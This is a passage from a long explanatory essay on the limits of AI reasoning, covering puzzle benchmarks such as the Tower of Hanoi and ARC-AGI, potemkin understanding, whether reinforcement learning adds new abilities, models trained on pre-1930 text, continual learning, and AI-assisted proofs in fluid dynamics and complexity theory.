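
*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the answer format for the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution needs more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write in one answer. When the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves, models including Claude Opus 4 and o3 usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered the program, which appears in many textbooks.

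A second puzzle, River Crossing, had a worse flaw, because some of the versions that Shojaee and colleagues used have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used only solvable versions and found that models could solve puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, where the solution takes only 255 moves and fits easily into an answer.

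Occasional slips could explain much of this. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and one wrong move ruins the solution. It would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. People who understand the procedure perfectly would also slip, but they might notice the difficulty and look for a tool.

By 2026 some models were making such tools. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how Astra played an unfamiliar maze game with a computer that could run code. Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

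### Right definitions, wrong examples

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question exposes the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this idea precise. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F,

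f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It can then correctly answer every question in a set that would demonstrate understanding in a person, and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Yet when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the time to produce a suitable example and 40% of the time to edit one correctly. It was wrong about 28% of the time when asked to recognise examples, which the paper reports as 55% because it uses a scale where random guessing counts as 100%. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of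 the seven trained heavily in step-by-step reasoning, was no better overall.

Many teachers would dispute Mancoridis and colleagues' assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Physics students often recite Newton's third law and then say that a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes on the lorry. Some of the models' mistakes are much stranger, though. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't. A person who knew enough to spot that mistake would be unlikely to make it.

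### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that tests of skill are a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough training. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, but its core is

GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, meaning how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E is its relevant experience. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

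Chollet's ARC puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid and what it turns into. In one puzzle, the starting grids have green lines on a black background, and the finished grids add yellow to every area that green completely encloses. The solver then gets a new starting grid, perhaps with a gap in one shape's outline, and has to colour every square of the finished grid correctly.

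*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, so four years of larger pretraining runs had barely raised the score. At the end of 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason in long written chains, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Later models overcame this weakness, but larger pretraining runs alone had not been enough to remove it.

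ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and at least two people solved each one in the foundation's tests. In that year's contest, which tightly limits computing power, the winning program scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Another entry, trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It was over 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3, so a suitable method can produce much of the performance that people credit to size.

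### Games without instructions

In March 2026, Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games with no stated rules or goal. People with no training solved all 135 of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If h is the number of actions a good human player needed for a level and a is the number the model needed, a completed level earns

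min(1, (h / a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as a human to finish a level gets 25%. The foundation planned to stop models after five times the human number, when finishing a level would still earn 4%. The first scores were all below 1%, so the models were failing to finish nearly all the levels.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
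| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The early failures looked much like potemkin understanding. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player has to turn a bucket and pour paint to copy a picture. By its sixth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified which action turned the bucket and which poured, but it never combined the two. Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves as a result.

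Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the paint game after OpenAI changed two settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the low official score had puzzled the company because the same model had solved long-open problems in mathematics. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and cut off older material. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the older material.

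This kind of software doesn't seem to deserve the credit for Astra's 99.9%, although Ana Maria Constantin (2026) gives it that credit in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The software contains nothing about the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly. Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out software built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An earlier experiment shows why he makes this distinction. With software that people had written for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on one it hadn't seen.

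With its memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra was still expensive, though. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or around $340 a game if the test set has about 55 games. Human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus another $5 for each one they finished.

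Astra's results do not settle whether it is intelligent in Chollet's sense. Counting actions measures only the experience a model gains during the game, while his formula also counts relevant knowledge and practice from before it. A developer could have trained its models on thousands of similar games once the format was public. The Decoder describes a relevant test, a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 had beaten earlier models by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3, but it improved far less on Witness. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who built the test, says this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though it can't show what data Anthropic used.

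Witness is perhaps the closest equivalent to *GSM-Symbolic* for a 2026 model. In both tests, performance depended on whether a problem resembled familiar ones, but the unfamiliar problems in Witness were much harder.

### Jagged intelligence

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell writes that in people, skill at one task is a good guide to skill at similar tasks, while AI systems can do extremely well on some problems and then fail at others that look no harder. In July 2026, Alberto asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that could refute a mathematical conjecture could solve fewer than one in ten games that most people can manage. Alberto added that models would master the games by the end of the year if the trend continued. Models with memory features did so by September.

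Mitchell argues that this unevenness makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training cutoff and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. Networks can also rely on shortcuts, like the metal markers in the chest X-rays. One network was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Tests designed for people also rely on test-takers not having memorised much of the internet.

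She traces the problem to how models learn. People are curious, have bodies, act on the world and care about the results, while a language model passively predicts text. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against part of this explanation, because the models still have no bodies but now explore unfamiliar games efficiently. However, the games are small, always respond in the same way and have a definite end. The foundation points this out and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

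*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office. None did the work as well as Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capability index. Part of the gap may arise because the models lacked context an employee would have, so these failures are weaker evidence of poor understanding than an arithmetic error would be. They do show that a high benchmark score still overstates what a model can do on the job.

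### Why do models need so much data?

Models train on far more words than people need to learn a language. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern's essay from the previous section, reviews the usual explanations and finds them all unsatisfying. Being able to choose what to explore may not explain why children learn quickly, because their choices don't look very informative. Many watch the same video hundreds of times. The essay also reports that training on data from robots has not so far made models better at other things, which it should do if having a body were the key. Robots, however, have gained a lot from models trained on text. Learning rules modelled on the brain also do no better than the standard algorithm.

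Gwern suspects that models need so much data partly because they are too small. Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, several hundred times GPT-3's number of parameters. If this is right, further scaling of the right kind would reduce the need for data. Nobody has tested this on a network anywhere near the brain's size.

Trained models can learn some things from very little. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Comparing pretraining with childhood may therefore be unfair, since evolution had already shaped the child's brain. It would be fairer to compare how much an adult and a trained model each need to learn something new. By that measure, models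 do well when the new material fits into a conversation. The next section discusses whether they can keep what they learn.

### People have gaps too

Adults also fail problems when only the surface changes. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the solver has to say which ones to turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Most people choose A, or A and 3, but the answer is A and 7. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida the same problem with cards that stood for people and a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved the version with letters and numbers.

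Failing an altered problem doesn't prove a lack of understanding, or we would have to say that these students don't understand "if". It seems better to say that they understand it well in some settings and poorly in others, and the same can be true of a model. This reply works best when a model's failures are rare or have an obvious cause. It doesn't justify inferring competence elsewhere from a good exam result, which is the inference Mancoridis and colleagues criticized. We know roughly where people's gaps lie from centuries of teaching and examining them, but a model's gaps can change with each release.

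Models have barely improved on some of these failures. Gwern points out that adversarial examples still fooled standard networks in 2024, more than ten years after their discovery and despite many proposed defences. People are largely immune to them. By contrast, GPT-4o could handle new names and numbers in school maths problems in 2024, and written reasoning made the static ARC puzzles easy for models.

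A gap also matters more when it concerns the task at hand. Gwern mentions that people struggle to say which way Lincoln faces on an American penny, a coin many of them have handled thousands of times. This doesn't make them worse at counting change, but a model that subtracts small kiwis from the total has made a mistake about counting.

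## Can training give a network concepts it did not already have?

A model that fails at an unfamiliar game may need more practice, or it may lack a concept the game requires. On the fixed-representation view, scaling fixes only the first problem. The best case for this view is that pretraining rewards a network for drawing distinctions that help predict what people have already written, so the network learns versions of concepts people already have. Once training stops, the model can combine those concepts in its written reasoning but can't add to them. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters again, but it only strengthens attempts the model already makes. An idea that nobody had written down and that the model never produced by chance would then stay out of reach, however large the network became.

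### Combining, learning and revising

A model that writes a Shakespearean proof about prime numbers combines concepts it already has. A network that learns to represent numbers as rotations, as in the grokking experiments, gains a concept it lacked when training began. Revising a concept is harder, because the learner has to notice that something it relies on has failed. Many 18th-century chemists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones. They measured it and used it to make good predictions. But in 1798 Benjamin Thompson reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, which made little sense if the metal held a limited supply of fluid. Physicists eventually replaced caloric with the view that heat is the motion of particles.

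Combining is more powerful than it sounds. Negative numbers were the first section's example of a concept that somebody had to invent. Yet a pupil who knows only zero and the counting numbers can write 3 − 5 as the pair (3, 5), and treat two pairs as the same number under this rule:

(a, b) = (c, d) if a + d = b + c

The pair (3, 5) is then the same as (0, 2), because 3 + 2 = 5 + 0, and both stand for −2. Adding pairs place by place also gives the right answer. For example, (3, 5) + (4, 1) = (7, 6), which is the same as (1, 0), or 1. Mathematicians often define negative numbers this way, using only pairs, addition and equality.

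So a fixed stock of concepts doesn't by itself limit what someone can define. But the pupil could write down endlessly many other definitions, nearly all of them useless. It is harder to recognise that this definition is worth having, and then to become fluent enough to think with it. The fixed-representation view is most plausible as a claim about those two skills.

### What Constantin gave up

Constantin's 2023 essay used the chess program tied to one notation to introduce a harder problem. An agent in the real world has to keep pursuing its goal when its concepts change. Suppose an 18th-century machine's goal was to keep as much caloric as possible inside a house. When it learned that caloric didn't exist, it would have no goal left unless it could work out that what mattered was a warm house. People made this change easily and went on lighting fires. Constantin argued that nobody knew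 how to build a machine that could do the same, and so nobody knew how to build one that pursued goals coherently and persistently.

One reader replied that models can translate between two languages even when their training data has no direct translations between them. A model can do this if it represents something that sentences in both languages share, so its knowledge doesn't have to be tied to one format. Another reader took Constantin to mean that a machine must model itself well enough to notice when its concepts are mistaken, and that this would require many insights researchers lacked. This reader wasn't sure machine learning alone would produce such a design, but expected so much investment over the next decade that top researchers would work on the problem anyway.

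In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin gave up the essay's main premise, that machine learning was not on course to acquire whatever makes human, or even animal, intelligence special. She changed her mind mostly because of the industry's willingness to pay. For example, investors put $675 million into the robotics company Figure AI and reportedly almost $300 million into another, Skild. Such spending makes it more likely that someone will fund a method for revising concepts.

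She kept some narrower doubts. She still didn't expect a model trained only on existing digital data to invent molecular nanotechnology. She was also willing to bet that no drug would enter clinical trials without laboratory tests before the animal tests, no matter how good AlphaFold became at predicting protein structures. She thought papers and manuals leave out too much of what an experimenter needs to know. This doubt is more about information than concepts, since a chemist with perfect concepts would still have to test the drug. She also still thought that humans and other mammals have a capacity for goal-seeking that the models of the time lacked, though she admitted she didn't fully understand what it was.

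### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning is an obvious place to look for new abilities, because it rewards success instead of resemblance to human text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

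pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, 256 independent attempts will include at least one success 92% of the time. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@256 can therefore produce the right answers, but does so in only a small share of its attempts.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 2,000 competition math problems and tested it on 821 others.

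| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning almost tripled a model's success rate on the first attempt, but that the original model solved more problems when each had 256 attempts. On 30 problems from a 2024 American competition, the original model solved 23 given many attempts, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses explain little of the original model's success. When they read its solutions to the hardest problems, they found at least one sound argument for five of the six problems they could judge. The original model also assigned the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own most likely solutions. They concluded that the training had not introduced new ways of reasoning.

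Pass@k can fall even if a model can still solve every problem it could solve before. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to 0.1% on the other, its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. The model can still solve the second problem, but it is 50 times less likely to do so on any one attempt. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the results as a sign that training moves probability between problems, rather than as an absolute ceiling on what the model can solve.

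The narrowing has appeared repeatedly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found it in the larger Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That experiment cost only about three dollars, and on a 30-problem test, a fall of that size would amount to one problem. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also found the narrowing with standard training, but a model trained with a modified method lost the ability to solve only 2.8% of problems and gained the ability to solve another 6.3%. The narrowing therefore seems to depend partly on the training method.

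*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to too much training on problems that a model can already solve. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 90% barely changes pass@256, which was already almost 100%, but the training can make the model less likely to try other approaches. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above that of the original model. The trained model could also solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times. This is evidence that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, although 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for the original model. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

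Researchers who trained models for longer have made stronger claims. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps. They reported that it solved kinds of logic puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and that the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Training may also benefit agents that use tools differently. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, on one category of task, the original model led by 36.3% to 33.5% with a single attempt, but the trained model led by 81% to 77% with 64 attempts. The paper concludes that training let the agent solve problems that the original could not solve with any number of attempts, but a four-point lead at 64 attempts can't establish that.

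Reinforcement learning might also produce new abilities without new concepts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If training raises a model's success on each step from 80% to 98%, its chance of completing a 50-step solution rises from about one in 70,000 to 36%. Someone testing the model before training would reasonably say that it couldn't solve the problem, even though it could already get each step right most of the time.

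This explanation fits most of the evidence. Reinforcement learning at the scale of these experiments mainly makes existing steps more reliable, and reliable steps can add up to results that were previously out of reach in practice. Another kind of training can add new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, outperformed its original version no matter how many attempts each was given, though the new ways of reasoning came from the stronger model.

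Even if more reinforcement learning can improve models further, it may take a lot of computing power. In October 2025, Ord estimated from the labs' published charts that using 100 times as much computing power to answer questions typically raised a model's score from 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. By a rougher estimate, an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much.

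One reason is that an attempt may run to thousands of tokens and then receive a single mark, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Pretraining gives the network something to learn from at every token. The early gains were still inexpensive, because the labs had been spending so little on reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase barely raised their total cost. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

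Ord's estimates rest on a few charts, some with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better algorithms could change them. But they suggest why reinforcement learning might be better at choosing among a model's ideas than at giving it new ones. A reward can show that an attempt failed without any hint of the missing concept.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Reinforcement learning has gone well beyond what people knew about chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules, played millions of games against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the network for concepts that expert players didn't already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal representation, so a position could contain more or less of it. They kept concepts that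 fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and tried more positions of the same kind. All four improved. With only four players, ordinary practice may account for some of the improvement, but the experiment is still good evidence that the network contained teachable ideas that people had not put there.

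These ideas were implicit in the rules of chess, as a defender of the fixed-representation view could point out. But every theorem of arithmetic is implicit in the axioms, and we still credit mathematicians with finding them. The defender could better argue that chess is unusually easy to explore. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so even random play sometimes wins, and the rules determine the result of every game exactly.

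A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step. Random choices would almost never produce a proof, so the model has to start from patterns it learned from people. Yue and colleagues explain that attempts that depart far from those patterns usually end in nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it had already learned.

AlphaZero also relied on an encoding of the board that its programmers chose. Like the program in Constantin's essay, it could not read a game in a different notation. It learned new concepts for playing chess, but it never had to revise its idea of a piece or a square.

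### Models that know nothing after 1930

Testing whether a language model can reach new ideas is hard when it has already read about nearly all the known ones. Some researchers therefore train models only on old text and check whether the models reach ideas that came later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

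In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether such models could learn to write Python, although the training text predates digital computers. They gave the models a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than equivalent ones trained on the web, but improved slowly with scale.

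All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, the prompt contained a function that encoded text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write a function to decode it. The model copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest this shows that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts and so few sensible changes available, the model could have found the same answer by trial and error.

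They also measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared several historical models with a modern one. The 1930 model needed 41% more bits per byte for text from after its cutoff than for earlier text, and Llama 3.1, with a 2023 cutoff, needed 42% more. A model with an 1875 cutoff needed only 19% more, but it was also poor at predicting text from before its cutoff, so a low figure isn't necessarily a sign of foresight. New names and changes of style also raise these figures, so they are weak evidence about whether a model could have produced a later idea.

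Researchers have also tried asking models for the ideas directly. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described the photoelectric effect to it, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the phenomena. The novelist Robin Sloan asked the 1930 model whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic. It answered no, but Claude Shannon showed in 1937 that they do, and engineers have designed digital circuits on that principle ever since. Sloan acknowledges that the test was unfair because nobody had trained the model to reason at length.

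In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the failure is more fundamental. He distinguishes abduction, which proposes an explanation that nobody has considered, from deduction, which draws consequences from rules, and induction, which finds rules in many examples. Like Deutsch, he argues that Einstein can't have found general relativity by summarising data. He accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, but calls it structurally incapable of jumping to those assumptions itself. He suggests that models would need physically consistent simulations of the world as a basis for such a jump.

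A language model might still be able to make this jump, because Einstein worked partly from conflicts between existing theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance, while special relativity allowed nothing to travel faster than light. Both theories were in print by 1911, so a model could learn about the conflict from text. Language models also propose untested explanations all the time. They may lack the judgement to choose which ones to take seriously, rather than a mechanism for producing them.

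The historical models are too weak to settle this. The 1930 model took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a fifteenth of the GPT-3 total. Much of its text came from poor machine transcriptions of old books, and training on these was less than a third as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The supply of historical text may therefore run out long before these models match a frontier model of 2026.

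Success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge gets into the training data through wrongly dated documents and modern footnotes. The 1930 model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test.

### Learning after training ends

Einstein worked towards general relativity for eight years, and what he learned in one year changed what he could think in the next. A language model normally works with fixed parameters. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects danger from AI that learns in a different way, argued in 2026 that imitation can't make up for this. A learner that keeps changing follows a rule like

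θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + the change caused by experience t

where θₜ stands for its parameters at step t. After a million steps, its knowledge depends on all the earlier ones. In practice, the only way to find out what it will know is to carry out the steps.

For example, a network with fixed parameters could learn to imitate a half-trained AlphaZero by studying its games. But to imitate AlphaZero as it would be after a million more games, the network would have to work out everything AlphaZero would learn from those games, and it would be much simpler to train AlphaZero for longer.

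Byrnes argued that a model can use concepts fluently only when they are in its parameters. He therefore expected a model to fail badly if someone filled its context with many complex, interrelated concepts that were absent from its training data. He also predicted that a group of models sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a century, relying only on very long contexts, would not invent new sciences. Nor did he think such a group could come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own parameters.

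The argument about imitation is convincing for long courses of learning, but the claim that models can't do this learning in context is weaker. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about 300 pages, and some models accept one or two million tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang from a grammar book in its context. But the book explains the language in terms of nouns, verbs and other concepts the model already has. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, though optimistic about progress in this area, grants that learning from context probably recombines existing representations rather than building new ones.

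New concepts become harder to handle when they depend on each other. If every concept is defined by two earlier ones, a concept ten layers up expands into about a thousand basic terms, and one thirty layers up into about a billion. People avoid this expansion by practising each layer until it becomes familiar. A model can look up definitions in its context as needed, which may work well for a few layers but would be impractical for advanced mathematics, where each step relies on many layers of earlier concepts.

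With external memory, models can also save notes, search old conversations and summarise their work when a context fills up. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes preserve conclusions better than skills. Still, human science depends on notes too. Each generation has to learn calculus again from books and practise it, and the models lack that practice.

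Retraining can supply that practice. Training a network only on new material tends to make it suddenly lose old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, but mixing in older material reduces the loss. Developers can also leave the main parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which works for minor updates but not for large changes of skill. When a lab trains its next model on text that includes recent discoveries, some made by earlier models, new concepts get into the parameters. People still choose the material, so this differs from the closed group that Byrnes had in mind.

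Some experimental systems update themselves while they are in use. Titans, a design from Google, includes a memory module that slightly changes its parameters when the input is unexpected. A successor called Hope updates different parts at different speeds, so that the fast parts can learn new material while the slow parts retain what was learned earlier. In one experiment, models were taught Manchu and then Kalamang. A standard model largely forgot the first language once the second was introduced, while a version with three speeds of memory performed almost as well as if it had learned each language separately.

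These systems were tiny compared with frontier models; the largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters. They would also be expensive to offer to the public, because companies save money by serving many users at once with the same parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a system with human-like learning would also have to gather its own training data and work out which problem it was trying to solve. Researchers at Anthropic were more hopeful, and one of them, Sholto Douglas, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

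Byrnes's claim about closed groups is the most doubtful, because AlphaZero was a closed system and trained new concepts into its own parameters. It could do this because the rules of chess determine who wins. A reader suggested that language models could do the same in mathematics with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Byrnes answered that people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. That is true, but a method can work without resembling what people do. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether a new definition was worth making. A system could judge definitions by whether they help it prove other theorems. The mathematical results of 2026, discussed in the next section, show how far models have got with checkable problems.

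In most sciences, nothing inside a data centre can do what the proof checker does. 张 describes teams building automated laboratories, in which an AI system plans an experiment, robots carry it out and the system uses the result to form its next hypothesis. Experiments in such a laboratory could correct a system's concepts, as Thompson's experiments with cannon corrected the chemists'. They would also give the system the contact with the physical world that Constantin still considers necessary.

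## What do AI's mathematical discoveries show about understanding?

A computer can check a mathematical discovery without any experiment, and AI systems have now gone well beyond what people knew in mathematics. The largest results came after OpenAI's pretraining loss fell to about 0.76. From September to November 2026, AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Mathematicians are still working out whether the systems formed new ideas or recombined methods people had already developed.

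### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to even out differences in speed. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether viscosity always keeps a smooth flow smooth, or whether the speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

In September, OpenAI proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Navier-Stokes*, a Portuguese-language report, the company gave groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a blowup. The successful group of about 10,000 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and reached the full solution about 88 hours after the start. In that solution, a vortex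 grows longer and thinner while its core spins ever faster.

The strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used it that same month to prove blowup for the Euler equations, and Tao (2026), a Fields medalist, explained how it works. The mathematicians start with a flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then they add a smaller ripple to that. The ripples hardly affect the larger flow, which keeps the calculation manageable. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed an outside force that was not perfectly smooth, and the new work removed that limitation.

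*What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents mainly followed the same two researchers. Buckmaster and Alpöge have asked whether OpenAI also used their unpublished work, which the company denies. Either way, people supplied the plan, and the agents took it further than its inventors had.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force at all, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the proof follows one of the paths experts had expected. It relies on a flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. If a flow obeys the equations, so does a copy that is half as wide, moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. Suppose a flow turns into such a copy after one second. The copy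 does the same after a quarter of a second, and so on:

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

The speed doubles infinitely often before 4/3 seconds have passed. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build a flow that almost behaves like this, and then proved that an exact one exists nearby.

### The permanent

The determinant and the permanent are each calculated from a square table of numbers, called a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, either formula has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut taught to mathematics students finds the determinant in under a thousand multiplications and divisions, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP.

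On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains Anthropic's. It shows that any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least about this many steps for an n-by-n matrix:

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

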